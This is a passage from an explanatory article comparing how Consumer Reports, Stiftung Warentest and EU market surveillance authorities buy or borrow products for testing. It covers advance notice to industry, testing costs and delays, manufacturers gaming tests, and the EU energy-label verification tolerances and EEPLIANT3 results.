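
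The products go to the organization's own laboratories, where its own employees test them. For electronics, this typically takes three to four weeks.

Buying a product anonymously keeps the maker from knowing who will test it, but the testers can still see the brand. When Consumer Reports tests a loudspeaker, two trained listeners compare it with reference speakers, using the same recordings every time, and a third listener settles a tie. The listeners always know which speaker they are hearing, AppleInsider reports. They may therefore give a famous brand a higher score because they expect it to sound good. Consumer Reports also measures speakers in a soundproof chamber, which provides a check on the listeners, but only a blind test would rule out this bias.

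### Loans and the rule against samples

Consumer Reports says on its website that "we accept no sample products for testing". But Maria Rerecich, who directed its electronics testing in 2018, told AppleInsider that the organization sometimes borrowed products for testing, though it never kept free products.

They are compatible if the rule covers only the products that Consumer Reports rates. Rerecich also said, "We rate products that we have purchased in regular retail channels." Consumer Reports similarly says it buys all the products it tests "to generate our ratings". The Mazda CX-5 fits this reading, since the organization used the borrowed car for an early review and a purchased one for its road test. The website's wording is still broader than the practice, and a reader could easily conclude that Consumer Reports never uses a manufacturer's unit.

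Borrowed products are most useful for early impressions. Consumer Reports sometimes publishes a "First Look" at a high-profile product, often within a day of receiving it. The unit could come from the maker or from a shopper who bought it on the first day of sale. Readers need to know which, because the doubts about review units apply only to units supplied by the maker.

Even after an honest loan, a tester who enjoyed the well-prepared press car may be slightly kinder to the ordinary one that arrives later. But the maker has much less power over Consumer Reports than over a site that depends on launch reviews. If the maker stopped lending, Consumer Reports would lose an early article but could still publish the rating.

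### When Consumer Reports contacts the maker

Consumer Reports sometimes contacts manufacturers about its tests before it publishes the results. Mark Connelly, then its director of testing, told AppleInsider that staff contact the maker when they have questions or when "things don't add up". They may speak to engineers, press officers or lawyers. Jennifer Shecter, who handled much of this contact, said the organization also asks for comment before it publishes criticism of a company.

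After an anonymous purchase, the maker can no longer choose the unit, but it can still affect the result. It may explain a setting that the testers got wrong, argue that the unit is faulty or offer new software. In 2016, Consumer Reports declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro because of its battery life, then reversed that decision after a few weeks of discussion with Apple. The discussion followed publication, so some readers will have seen only the original verdict.

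Like RTINGS.com's retests, contacting the manufacturer in this way pushes scores upward if it happens only after bad results. Connelly's rule avoids this if staff are equally suspicious of results that look too good. For example, the first Crucial P2 wrote data at about twice its rated speed, which would have been a good reason to call the manufacturer.

Manufacturers also visit Consumer Reports between tests to describe their upcoming products, which helps it plan its purchases. A company that has just presented a new phone can expect a test, but it doesn't know when or where a shopper will buy the phone.

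### How Stiftung Warentest chooses and buys

Stiftung Warentest gets ideas for tests from readers, its own staff, market research and talks with other testing organizations. According to its annual report for 2023, its staff survey the market, set criteria and select the products for each test of goods. They then buy the samples anonymously in shops, "just like regular customers", as Stiftung Warentest puts it.

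The 2009 guide by the Federation of German Industries (BDI) explains how Stiftung Warentest narrows down a market. The foundation may start with washing machines as a product group, settle on a segment such as front-loaders that spin at about 1,400 revolutions per minute, and then pick brands and models. BDI lists price, market share, nationwide availability and technical features among the criteria. The foundation also considers whether two products are the same machine under different names, and how many products it can afford to test.

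A tester that buys every unit honestly could still mislead readers by leaving out strong competitors. German courts give Stiftung Warentest wide but not unlimited discretion over which products it tests. After its magazine published a test of ski bindings in 1969, a leading manufacturer sued, complaining among other things that the selection was not a representative cross-section of the market. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1975. It held that a test must be neutral, competent and a genuine attempt to be correct, and that a deliberately one-sided selection of products would exceed the tester's discretion.

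After the purchase, an independent laboratory measures the products, and Stiftung Warentest turns the measurements into grades. This involves more outsiders than Consumer Reports needs, so the foundation's statutes require it to bind the laboratories to secrecy by contract.

Installation can compromise the anonymity of the purchase. The laboratory has to set up each product as the maker instructs, and some manuals require the maker's own customer service to put the appliance into operation. In that case, BDI's guide advises the foundation's expert advisers to discuss how the laboratory should arrange this. A technician sent by the maker would know which unit was being tested and could adjust it. An independent technician who followed the same instructions would avoid this problem.

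Neither the foundation's description of its work nor BDI's guide lists any exceptions to buying in shops. But the guide's advice to discuss the purchase of samples suggests that some products may have to be obtained another way.

### Who hears about a planned test

Although Stiftung Warentest buys in secret, companies often know that a test is coming. Its statutes (*Satzung*, 2014) give industry a formal role in planning. Six of the advisory council's 18 members represent consumers, six represent industry and trade, and six are independent. The board must inform the council in writing of planned comparative tests at least 18 days before the council meets. The notice period was 24 days until the statutes changed in January 2008.

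The notice goes to the council, not to each maker, but trade associations can pass it on to companies. BDI, which nominates two of the industry members, explains the process in undated tips for companies. Associations that want to change or oppose a test should send their reasons at least eight days before the meeting, which leaves them as little as ten days to consult their members.

Industry representatives can't stop a test on their own. If the council objects to a plan, the board may present it again, and a second objection needs three quarters of all members, or 14 of the 18. The industry representatives and independent members together have only 12 votes. Even if the council did reach 14, the foundation's supervisory board could still approve the test by a unanimous vote.

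Proposing a change is easier. BDI advises companies to propose one if, for example, a new generation of products is about to come out. A delay can then help readers, who would otherwise get a test of models that are disappearing from the shops. It can also spare a company a bad verdict on its current model.

Companies learn more when the foundation sets up a panel of three to ten experts to advise on a test. It asks the council and associations to suggest members, normally giving them four weeks. BDI passes the request to its member associations, which pass it on to companies. Under the rules in BDI's 2009 guide, the foundation then invited the experts at least four weeks before the panel met and sent them a draft test program two weeks before the meeting.

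The 18 days' notice to the council, the four weeks for suggestions and the four weeks for invitations add up to 74 days, so people in the industry could know about an ordinary test more than ten weeks before the panel discussed it. In urgent cases, the two later periods could each shrink to two weeks, reducing the total to 46 days.

Council and panel members must keep the plans secret until publication, and those who don't can lose their seats. But they may consult other experts in their industry as far as the work requires. BDI recommends that panel members consult experts in their own company, who must then keep the plans secret too. Several people at a company with an employee on the panel may therefore know about the test without anyone having broken the rules.

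The panel discusses the segment, the test methods, the main features of the grading and the presentation of the results, but not the brands and models. At that stage, a washing machine maker might know that the foundation will test front-loaders at 1,400 revolutions per minute, but not which of its models the foundation will choose or which shop will sell it.

Later, the foundation sends the final program to every supplier whose product it intends to include. A supplier then has a chance to influence the samples, through what it ships to shops, only if the foundation's staff have not yet bought them. BDI's guide says only that suppliers get the program "at a later time" than the panel.

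The foundation's board may also withhold the early notice, with the supervisory board's consent, if there is a justified fear that the notice would make the results less objective or accurate. It must then inform the council and convene the panel as soon as the reason no longer applies, and in any case before the editorial deadline. This exception would suit a test in which a warned company could quickly change what it sells.

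Stiftung Warentest has probably revised its 2014 statutes, because they provide for an annual federal grant that ended in 2023. The exact periods may therefore have changed. But the main arrangements remain. In the foundation's current description, the council has the same three groups and can veto projects, and the 2023 procedure still includes the panel and the program for suppliers.

In 2001, the foundation introduced "continuous testing" for fast-changing products. One panel advises it for up to two years, and the test program stays as constant as possible, so the foundation can publish results while the products are still on sale. Makers of these products can therefore almost always expect the foundation to buy something soon, even without a notice.

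### What a maker can do with the warning

Anonymous buying makes cheating much more expensive, even when the maker knows about the test. Suppose a company ships 10,000 washing machines to shops in the month when the foundation buys one. If the company supplied the test unit, it would need only one good machine. To be certain that an anonymous buyer gets a good one, it would have to improve all 10,000, which would cost €200,000 at €20 per machine. If it spent €20,000 to improve only 1,000, there would be a 10 percent chance that the foundation bought one of them.

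Customers who bought the other improved machines would also benefit. If the company kept the improvement, the test would have achieved what a consumer organization hopes for. But the company could go back to cheaper parts after the test, as in a silent component substitution.

Some companies might consider €200,000 well spent. According to BDI's tips, a bad verdict often reduces sales, and contracts between makers and retailers sometimes contain clauses about test verdicts. Makers can also use the foundation's logo to advertise a good result. The calculation is even less reassuring for a product that sells slowly, because the maker would have to improve or replace only a few units in the shops.

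Advance notice of the test methods also lets a manufacturer design a product to do well in exactly the tests that count toward the grade. Anonymous purchase doesn't prevent this, because every unit on sale would have the same design. The methods can't stay secret for long anyway, because the foundation repeats many tests and manufacturers study the earlier ones. Consumer Reports says that some companies use its test standards in their own quality control. This is good for buyers if the tests reflect ordinary use.

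The case for consulting industry is also strong, because engineers who make washing machines know which measurements are unreliable and which standards are about to change. An error in the method would affect every product in the test, however carefully the foundation bought them. The foundation makes the final decision on the program, but it must give written reasons when it departs from the panel's majority on important points.

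The consultation may also help the foundation in court, since German judges expect a competent and fair procedure. According to BDI, no final judgment has ever ordered the foundation to pay damages. BDI, which represents the companies that might sue, warns them that lawsuits are usually slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed.

The foundation's openness seems a reasonable risk for mass-produced products. Its anonymous buying keeps makers from choosing the unit tested, which would be their easiest way to cheat. The risk would be smaller if the foundation always bought before it sent out the program and bought again some months after publication.

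### Services and working conditions

Stiftung Warentest tests services through trained mystery shoppers who pose as ordinary customers, because a bank or delivery company can change its behavior faster than a manufacturer can change its washing machines. If a bank knew that testers were coming, it could tell its advisers to be especially careful that week.

The order of the steps is also different for services. Under the 2023 procedure, the expert panel gives its advice and the foundation sends the program to suppliers during the evaluation stage, after the testing is done. BDI's guide likewise mentions panels that meet after the fieldwork. The council may still know about the project in advance, but the companies get the details too late to prepare.

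Since 2004, the foundation has also examined how the companies behind some products treat their workers and the environment. It can't learn this by anonymously buying a toy or a carton of orange juice, so it has to send the companies questionnaires, visit factories and interview employees, which requires the companies' permission.

In 2023, some toy companies that Stiftung Warentest investigated disclosed nothing useful, while others were more open than the foundation had expected. For its orange juice investigation, the foundation also did its own research in Brazil, the main supplier country, and asked the companies about the problems it found there.

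When a company refuses to answer, the foundation publishes the refusal. BDI's 2009 guide describes a six-step scale that runs from very strong commitment down to a verdict for companies that refused to answer and about which the foundation had no other information. The foundation kept these verdicts separate from the grades for product quality. This was sensible because the verdict on working conditions depended partly on what the company agreed to show, while the quality grade was based on a unit that the maker had not chosen.

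### Before and after publication

Every supplier in a Stiftung Warentest product test can check the measurements of its own product before publication, but it doesn't see its grade. The foundation doesn't allow suppliers to exchange these results. A supplier can get the finished article on request one day before the magazine goes on sale, which gives it time to prepare a response but hardly enough to prevent publication.

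Afterwards, companies can inspect the laboratory's report. According to BDI's tips, they can also buy back the test samples some months after publication. This is a useful safeguard because a maker that disputes a result can examine the unit that was tested, and might find a manufacturing fault or transport damage. The drawback is that readers have been using the verdict for months by then.

Accidents sometimes destroy samples before testing is finished. In 2023, the foundation ran an endurance test of cordless lawnmowers meant to simulate ten years of use. One mower caught fire and burned the test equipment and other mowers waiting to be tested. The fire reduced its battery to a charred block, and nobody could establish the cause. The foundation published the test on schedule, without grades for durability. If it had kept another retail sample of each model elsewhere, it could have repeated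 the endurance test later, but it would have had to buy a second set of mowers.

Consumer Reports does not keep the products it borrows. It sells subscriptions to data and insights from its tests and surveys to manufacturers, regulators and researchers, and puts the fees toward its nonprofit work. Some manufacturers are therefore its customers, but this gives them no control over which units its shoppers buy. Stiftung Warentest's statutes also allow it to sell results it has already published, as well as test reports without identifying details.

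### How the two approaches compare

The table sets out the main differences for tests of goods.

| | Consumer Reports | Stiftung Warentest |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys | Employees and secret shoppers | Employees |
| Who tests | Its own employees | Independent laboratories |
| What makers learn before the test | No formal notice, but makers present coming products | Industry representatives hear of planned tests, and suppliers receive the program |
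| Contact before publication | When staff have questions or plan to criticize a maker | Every supplier receives its measurements |

Consumer Reports reveals less before it buys, and fewer outsiders handle its samples. But it decides case by case when to contact a maker, so two companies with similar results may not get the same chance to respond. Stiftung Warentest treats suppliers more equally because it gives each one the test program and the results for its own products, but it has to rely on many people in industry to keep a secret.

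Smaller testers can buy their own units without such a system. RTINGS.com has no advisory council, and it buys a second unit from a different retailer when a brand objects. This protects the choice of unit about as well as the larger organizations' methods do. But its readers don't get the benefit of the formal check of measurements that German suppliers can make before publication.

When the motoring club ADAC can't buy anonymously and instead draws units at random from a larger batch, the reliability of the sample depends on where the batch comes from. A random draw from a warehouse that supplies shops is nearly as good as a purchase. If the maker assembled the batch for the test, it can have chosen only good units, and the random draw will select from those.

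## What buying costs in money, time and depth

Buying a product costs more than borrowing it, but the difference is smaller than it looks from a testing budget, because most of the budget pays for the tests and the tester can often resell the product. Similarly, waiting for a product to reach the shops accounts for only part of the delay before a verdict.

### What Consumer Reports pays for cars

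Consumer Reports budgets more than $30 million a year for over 10,000 products and services, or about $3,000 each. That includes testing and reviewing as well as shopping, so it is little help in estimating the cost of the purchases alone.

The figures for cars are clearer. Consumer Reports tests about 50 a year and spent more than $2 million on cars in one recent year, or roughly $40,000 per car. It gets much of this back by reselling them. According to a Sun Journal article that seems to date from the mid-2000s, Consumer Reports sold each car after about 7,000 miles to an employee chosen by lottery, usually for 20 to 30 percent less than it had paid. At that rate, $2 million worth of cars would cost $400,000 to $600,000 after resale, or $8,000 to $12,000 each. The discount may be different today, partly because Consumer Reports now buys more electric cars.

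The other costs would remain even if carmakers lent every car. The auto test center covers 327 acres, has a full-time staff of about 30 and recently added a driving loop that cost $1 million. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, which is a guess, employing the staff costs at least five times as much as the cars do after resale.

Buying takes a much larger share of the budget for a reviewer who works alone. Denison estimates that buying televisions would cost $85,000 a year after resale, which might well match the reviewer's salary. This helps explain why large laboratories buy and most reviewers borrow, even if both care equally about independence.

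### Stiftung Warentest's accounts

Stiftung Warentest spent €7.3 million on its investigations in 2023, not counting its own staff. This was 11.9 percent of its spending, compared with 50.8 percent for staff. The accounts don't separate the price of samples from other costs, such as laboratory fees. Even if all of this money had gone to the year's 133 product tests, and none to tests of services or market overviews, the average would have been only about €55,000 per test.

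Readers pay for most of this through the foundation's magazines, website and books, which brought in 78 percent of its income in 2023. Another 9 percent came from companies that paid to advertise with its logo, at prices starting at €11,300 for one year. The logo fees give the foundation a financial reason to award good grades, which anonymous buying does not remove. The incentive is probably weak, because readers bring in almost nine times as much and might leave if they stopped trusting the grades.

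The foundation also retests some of the products licensed to carry its logo to see whether their quality has changed. It checked 72 in 2023 and found no changes it objected to, but in 2022 it had to terminate one product's license. Such checks can catch a manufacturer changing a component without announcing it, though only in products whose makers have paid for the logo.

For expensive products, the foundation shares the cost with consumer organizations in other countries. In 2023 it tested televisions, cameras, smartphones and several other types of electronics with partners in International Consumer Research & Testing (ICRT), an association of such organizations. It also tested six heat pumps in a joint European project, because buying and transporting them is costly and hard to organize. Sharing the cost lets the partners include more models, and the foundation reports that it covers nearly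 the whole relevant market in many product groups.

Joint testing works only if the partners' shops sell the same models. Even then, units sold under the same name in different countries may contain different parts, as the Adata drives did. The partners could check for this by each buying one unit locally and comparing a few measurements.

### From launch to verdict

A tester who buys a product has to wait until shops have it and the maker allows them to sell it. For a car, several more stages follow. The table combines current figures from Consumer Reports with one from around 2008, when WardsAuto visited the Consumer Reports test track.

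| Stage | Time | Would a loan shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a car to buy | Until dealers have it, or longer if there is a queue | Yes |
| Driving 2,000 miles to break the car in | Several weeks | No |
| More than 50 tests | About a month (around 2008) | No |

Statisticians then calculate the ratings, and editors write the report. The full program takes "a few months", according to Consumer Reports' *First Drive* (2024), an early review of Tesla's Cybertruck electric pickup.

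Only the first stage results from buying the car. The others would take as long with a borrowed car, if the maker let the testers keep it. But press loans typically last a week, and the staff would have to drive about 285 miles a day just to finish the break-in. Consumer Reports estimates that most car publications spend between a day and a week with a car. These publications' reviews therefore come out sooner partly because they borrow cars and partly because they do less testing.

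Electronics need less time, but the delay is still significant. AppleInsider reported in 2018 that testing took three to four weeks. Even if Consumer Reports' shoppers bought a phone on launch day, the verdict would appear about a month after the reviews by people who had received early units.

### The five-year wait for a Cybertruck

Consumer Reports ordered a Cybertruck in December 2019 and published its first-drive review nearly five years later, in October 2024. Edmunds, a car-buying site, paid its $100 deposit in November 2019, and its *We Bought a Tesla Cybertruck. Was It Worth the Wait?* describes almost the same delay.

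Most of this wait passed before Tesla delivered the first trucks to customers at the end of November 2023. For about four years there was no finished product to test, so anonymous buying didn't cause that part of the delay. Consumer Reports then waited up to ten months longer than the first customers. Anonymous buyers have to wait their turn, while a maker can give journalists earlier access.

The wait also limited the choice of version. Tesla offered Edmunds a dual-motor truck from the launch Foundation Series or a later place in the queue for the faster three-motor version. Edmunds took the dual-motor truck, and Consumer Reports also got a dual-motor Foundation Series. Consumer Reports paid $101,985, about two and a half times what it pays for a car on average, according to its *Tesla Cybertruck Road Test*. When a maker sells its most expensive versions first, an early buyer can't test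 the cheaper ones that may follow. But the truck was at least one that ordinary customers were receiving, rather than a specially chosen press car.

Nedelea (2024) reported on October 1, in *Consumer Reports Likes The Tesla Cybertruck. For Now, At Least*, that the early review was mostly positive. The later road test added measurements. The truck reached 60 mph in 4.1 seconds and drove 334 miles at a steady 70 mph, slightly more than its official range of 325 miles. It scored a few points below the Rivian R1T and the Ford F-150 Lightning. Anyone choosing among the three would have needed that comparison, which wasn't available in October.

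### Why short-lived products suffer most

A delay matters more for products that sell mostly in their first few months. If a car sells evenly for five years and the verdict comes three months after launch, only 5 percent of buyers have to choose without it. If a phone's monthly sales halve every three months, a verdict after one month comes too late for about a fifth of buyers, and one after three months comes too late for half.

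Cars can also be on sale for only a short time. Consumer Reports' *Volkswagen ID Buzz* says Volkswagen dropped the electric minivan for the 2026 model year, leaving only the remaining 2025 models for sale. People who wanted a new one had little time to use a rating that took months to produce.

Comparative tests can add another delay. If a tester buys all the phones for a comparison at once and repeats the exercise every year, a phone released just after the purchase waits almost a year to be tested. Continuous testing, which Stiftung Warentest has used since 2001, shortens this wait. The laboratory tests new models as they appear, and the foundation soon adds the results to online databases instead of holding them for a magazine article. In 2023, it used this method for many multimedia and computer products. Its *Jahresbericht 2020* gives televisions and cameras as examples of products it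 tests immediately after launch.

Buying products for testing more often can make the results useful to many more consumers. Suppose a phone's sales halve every three months and testing takes a month. On average, about 27 percent of the phone's buyers could still use the result if testers bought products once a year, compared with about 71 percent if they bought every month.

In continuous testing, the test program has to stay constant so that a phone tested in March can be compared with one tested in November. A new kind of feature may therefore go untested for a while. More frequent rounds also mean setting up the tests more often, which is easier to afford when several organizations share the cost.

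### What a buyer doesn't know

A buyer gets the finished product and its manual, but not the design documents, the maker's test results or the complaints it has received. David Champion, who ran Consumer Reports' test track when WardsAuto visited, knew of such complaints from his time working at Nissan. In the mid-1990s, the company was receiving complaints about wind noise in its Sentra, and he tried without success to get it fixed. He recalled that after Consumer Reports criticized the noise, the attitude at Nissan suddenly changed to "Fix it, now!"

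The testers found this fault without Nissan's records because anyone who drove the car could hear it. They would have been much less likely to find a part that usually fails after five years, although a carmaker may see the pattern in its warranty claims. Consumer Reports tries to fill this gap by surveying owners. According to Champion, most carmakers said Consumer Reports' reliability data matched their warranty data. However, a survey can reveal such a fault only after it has affected many owners.

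Testers who buy a product can still talk to the people who designed it. Around 2008, Consumer Reports received visitors from the car industry about once a week, most of them engineers. Champion thought engineers generally knew whether a weakness arose because a cost-cutter had overruled their proposal, which a tester can't learn from the car. A small reviewer can't expect as many visits, and neither it nor Consumer Reports can check everything the engineers choose to tell them.

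A buyer also misses the chance to report faults in a prototype before production starts. When Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, visited the track, Champion's staff showed him that the button for opening the tailgate of the new Ford Edge was hard to reach. Ford introduced a new design halfway through the 2007 model year, which was unusually quick for the industry, but people who had already bought an Edge kept the old design. The loss is smaller when software can fix the problem. After Consumer Reports measured very long braking distances in its Tesla Model 3, Tesla soon shortened them with an update that could also reach cars already on the road.

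### Destroying and keeping the product

A tester may destroy a product it owns, but it has to pay for each one. If Consumer Reports recovers 70 to 80 percent of a car's price by reselling it after testing, destroying the car would cost three to five times as much. Consumer Reports used to hit each car's bumpers six times with a hydraulic ram, then repair any damage before selling the car. It does not run full crash tests, and instead quotes results from the US government and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

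Testers can afford to buy several units of each cheaper product and to destroy them in tests. Consumer Reports crash-tested hundreds of child seats for its current ratings. It also tests about 500 tires a year to rate around 50 models, or about ten per model, and drives thousands of miles in western Texas to measure how fast the tires wear.

Long tests are easier when the tester doesn't have to return the product. In 2023, a laboratory working for Stiftung Warentest simulated seven years of use for beard trimmers by having them cut horsehair in a machine, then compared their cutting, noise and heat with when they were new. In another test that year, a washer-dryer developed problems during the endurance run. A reviewer who borrowed that machine for a week would probably have missed the problems, and the maker might have objected to getting a worn-out machine back after a longer loan.

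Testers also learn more about cars from everyday use. Consumer Reports' staff commute and run errands in the test cars for months and record what they like and dislike. Several of them found that the Cybertruck's turn-signal buttons on the steering wheel sometimes didn't respond, a failure that a single driver might have blamed on clumsiness.

Testers who buy a car also experience an ordinary delivery, while a press loan comes with a carefully prepared handover. The Cybertruck arrived with a dashboard cover that was damaged on both sides and not properly attached. Such defects are some evidence of how well the maker inspects finished cars, but one car isn't enough to establish how common they are. Consumer Reports therefore doesn't judge a model's reliability by the condition of its own car.

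A single test car can still support what owners report. In *'Consumer Reports' Director Offers An Inside Take On The Car Testing Process*, Glinton (2019) interviewed Jennifer Stockburger, who by then ran the test track. She said that Model 3 owners had reported problems with the glass, and that the rear window of Consumer Reports' own car had cracked. But even Consumer Reports doesn't keep its cars long enough to judge how they will age, since 7,000 miles is less than a year of driving for most owners.

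### Renting from the maker for a first impression

Consumer Reports rented an ID. Buzz from Volkswagen so it could write about the van before dealers had it. Its *First Drive* of the van, a midrange Pro S Plus with all-wheel drive, lists the price as $72,035 with options and delivery. According to the article, Consumer Reports planned to buy its own van later and put it through the full program before giving it an overall score. It had earlier rented an ID.4, a smaller electric Volkswagen, in the same way.

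Paying rent means the tester doesn't owe the maker a favor, but it changes little else. Volkswagen could still choose the van and its options, prepare it carefully, and refuse to rent out the next model if it disliked the article. The later purchase protects the rating because Volkswagen doesn't choose the van used for the road test.

The early article is less independent, but how much this matters depends on what it describes. The price, the number of seats and the position of the controls are the same in every van of that version, so readers can trust a description of them. Noise, acceleration and the fit of the interior panels can vary between vans or depend on how a van was prepared. A careful early article would therefore concentrate on the design and leave measurements for the purchased van. Consumer Reports largely did this with range, quoting 231 miles in its early article and later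 getting 244 in its own highway test.

### Checking a loan against a retail unit

A reviewer can also publish full results from a borrowed unit at launch, then buy the same version in a shop and repeat the most important measurements. Consumer Reports did an early drive of a borrowed Mazda CX-5 but later bought a different version, so the purchase was not a proper check on the borrowed car.

Reviewing borrowed products and later buying retail units to check them costs less than buying everything, especially if the reviewer checks only some products. Suppose a site reviews 40 borrowed products a year and afterwards buys eight of them, chosen at random. If a maker supplies one altered unit, the chance that the site checks that product is 20 percent. If the maker supplies five, the chance that the site checks at least one is about 69 percent. Altered firmware like MSI's would be easy to recognize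 once the site had a retail card.

Selection is much harder to detect, because one of any two units will be better even if neither was hand-picked. But a pattern may appear over several products. If the tests are exact, a review unit chosen as the best of ten will beat a random retail unit 10 times out of 11. In eight checks, hand-picked units would win about seven times and ordinary review units about four.

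Checking randomly chosen loan samples against retail units keeps some of the independence of buying, because the maker can't tell which samples will be checked. The checks don't help people who bought the product on the first day, and they work only if the site publishes what it finds. A site that wants the same maker's next product before launch has a reason not to publish an embarrassing result.

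## Purchase testing by European market surveillance authorities

Public authorities in the European Union also buy products anonymously as part of *market surveillance*, which means checking that products already on sale meet the law. If a product fails, they can publish the result and order the maker to correct the product, stop selling it or recall it. Market surveillance covers products as varied as toys and gas stoves, but the benefit of testing a purchased unit is clearest under the rules on energy use, because the authorities measure the same quantities that the maker has already declared.

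### Labels based on the maker's own figures

An EU energy label rates an appliance from A to G by its energy efficiency, so customers can compare models. Ecodesign rules set minimum requirements, mostly for efficiency, and companies may not sell products in the EU that fall short of them. Washing machines and televisions have to meet both sets of rules, but electric motors only have to meet the ecodesign requirements.

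With few exceptions, such as boilers, no outside laboratory has to test the product before it goes on sale. The maker determines the energy use, records it in the technical documentation, enters the model in an EU database called EPREL and supplies the label. It also puts the CE mark on the product. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020), this mark shows only that the maker considers the product compliant.

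A maker could therefore measure a golden sample, or declare a better figure than it measured. It has a commercial reason to do so. In a 2024 survey cited in the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 75 percent of people said the label directly influenced which home appliances they bought. Independent tests before sale would make this harder, but EPREL contains about two million models. The EU instead relies on makers' declarations, and national authorities check some products afterwards.

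### The power to buy under a cover identity

Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 requires member states to give market surveillance authorities at least the power to acquire product samples, "including under a cover identity", and to inspect and reverse-engineer them (European Union, 2024). An official can, for example, order a washing machine as a private customer. Member states may let authorities use these powers directly, through another public body or only after applying to a court. Authorities must act in proportion to the possible harm.

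Article 14 also lets authorities demand information that Consumer Reports or Stiftung Warentest could only ask for, including technical specifications, access to a product's built-in software where needed to judge compliance, and a list of other models with the same technical characteristics. The list matters because makers often sell one machine under several names.

A request for documents can warn the maker that a test may follow, as Stiftung Warentest's test program does. Authorities can sometimes avoid this by using EPREL, which has a section only they can see, as the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) explains. They can also buy the unit before requesting documents.

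If a product fails, the company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the authority issues an order. Member states may allow their authorities to reclaim the full cost of the case, including the laboratory tests, from the company, whereas a consumer organization has to pay for its tests whatever the result.

### How authorities check a washing machine

Each group of products has its own regulation with its own test procedure. For the labels on washing machines, this is Regulation (EU) 2019/2014.

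The authority compares the manufacturer's documents with one another. The declared values must not be better than those in the manufacturer's own test reports, and the label must not show better values than those declared. A model that breaks either rule fails without a laboratory test.

The authority first tests one unit. Because results differ slightly between laboratories and between units, the regulation sets a *verification tolerance*, the margin by which the authority's measurement may miss the declared value before the product fails. The tolerance for a washing machine's energy consumption is 10 percent. If the unit misses the declared value by more than the tolerance, the authority tests three more units of the same or an equivalent model and compares the average of those three, excluding the first unit, with the same limit.

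Suppose a maker declares that its 8 kg machine uses 47 kWh per 100 washes. With the tolerance, the limit is 51.7 kWh. The authority buys one and measures 53.0 kWh, so it has to test three more. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Three further units (kWh) | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 50.2, 52.4, 50.7 | 51.1 | Passes |
| Outcome B | 52.9, 51.5, 53.0 | 52.5 | Fails |

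In outcome A, the model passes even though two of the four units were over the limit and the last three used, on average, almost 9 percent more energy than declared. For a machine of this size, class A ends at just over 47 kWh, so a model that uses 51.1 kWh belongs in class B, but the authority would have to accept its A label.

### Why makers may not use the tolerance

The tolerance allows for uncertainty in the authority's test, and the regulation forbids manufacturers to use it when they declare their values. If they could, a manufacturer whose machines averaged 51 kWh could declare 47 and move from class B to class A. Its competitors would have to do the same, and labels across the market would understate consumption. Manufacturers would also lose the tolerance's protection, because a unit only slightly worse than average would exceed the limit.

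Laboratory tests alone can't enforce this ban. Suppose a maker declares 47 kWh for machines that average 50, and test results have a standard deviation of 2. A single unit will exceed 51.7 about 20 percent of the time, and the average of three others will do so about 7 percent of the time. The model fails only if both happen, and the chance of that is about 1.4 percent. An honest maker whose machines average 47 would practically never fail, but the procedure also catches few makers that understate consumption by a few percent.

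Comparing documents closes part of this gap. If the maker's own report records 50, declaring 47 is a violation that an official can find without buying anything. However, a maker that tested a golden sample may have a genuine report of 47. Officials could then find the difference only by testing a purchased unit, and it would usually fall within the tolerance.

Some regulations set no tolerance for the difference between a product's declared and measured values. In a joint test campaign called EEPLIANT3, authorities therefore had to choose their own margin for the heating and cooling capacity of air conditioners. For some space heater values, the lack of a tolerance made it hard to act against products that missed their declared figures.

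### Results of the EEPLIANT3 campaign

The EEPLIANT3 campaign ran from 2019 to 2024 and involved 24 authorities from 20 EU countries and Turkey. According to the *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024) by PROSAFE, which coordinated the campaign, the authorities looked for models that seemed suspicious or resembled products that had failed in the past, but also included popular models and new brands. They then checked the documents and sent some of the models that failed this check to accredited laboratories, preferring those that seemed likely to have technical faults as well.

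The document check alone did little to narrow down which models to test in the laboratory. In four of the six product groups, more than 90 percent of the models failed it, often because information was missing or wrong. Many of these faults were easy to fix. Authorities contacted the companies responsible for 88 water heaters and tanks with faulty documents, and the companies corrected the documents for 42 of these products. Inspectors therefore relied largely on their own judgment to choose models for the laboratory.

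The table shows the laboratory results.

| Product group | Models tested | Failed with one unit | Retested with three units | Failed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners | 47 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tumble dryers | 30 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Water heaters and tanks | 26 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Ventilation units | 30 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| Light sources | 80 | 62 | None reported | None reported |
| Local space heaters | 52 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
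| Total | 265 | 143 | 20 | 13 |

In total, 54 percent of the models failed the single test. The European Commission's figure of 43 percent counts only models whose energy performance missed the declared value by more than the tolerance. For example, all 30 tumble dryers met the energy efficiency requirements, but 12 failed on other values, such as how damp the laundry was at the end.

One unit's failure is only grounds for suspicion, and the authorities cleared 7 of the 20 models they retested. Five of these were air conditioners, whose results varied in a way that PROSAFE calls "puzzling". Some improvement is normal after a bad first result, just as Lensrentals' best lenses did slightly worse when retested. The share of confirmed failures among the 20 can't simply be applied to the other 123 models, because authorities could order a retest when the maker disputed the result, and a maker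 that knew its product was bad had little reason to dispute it.

The penalties were modest. For air conditioners, the campaign led to 13 fines totaling €46,600. The average fine, about €3,600, may not cover the cost of one laboratory test. Authorities also had 13 air conditioner products withdrawn from the market, which probably hurt the makers more than the fines did.

### What failure rates say about the whole market

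The authorities in EEPLIANT3 looked for products that broke the rules, so the failure rate they found is a poor estimate of the rate among all products on sale. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 models break the rules, and that inspectors pick out 60 percent of these and, by mistake, 10 percent of the rest. They will test 90 noncompliant models and 85 compliant ones, and 51 percent will fail, although only 15 percent of all the models break the rules.

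In 2019, the European Commission estimated that 10 to 25 percent of products broke the energy rules and that this reduced the energy savings by about 10 percent. The European Court of Auditors says the Commission could not provide a breakdown of these figures, so they are hard to check. The auditors also warn against applying the failure rates from EU-funded campaigns to the whole market.

Newer figures have similar limitations. By the end of 2025, authorities had recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections under the energy label rules since 2017, and 57 percent had found violations. These inspections include thorough document checks as well as laboratory tests. The rate may be too high because of how authorities chose products and also because of how they reported results. The auditors found that some authorities entered only failed products in the shared database, while others entered all their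 results.

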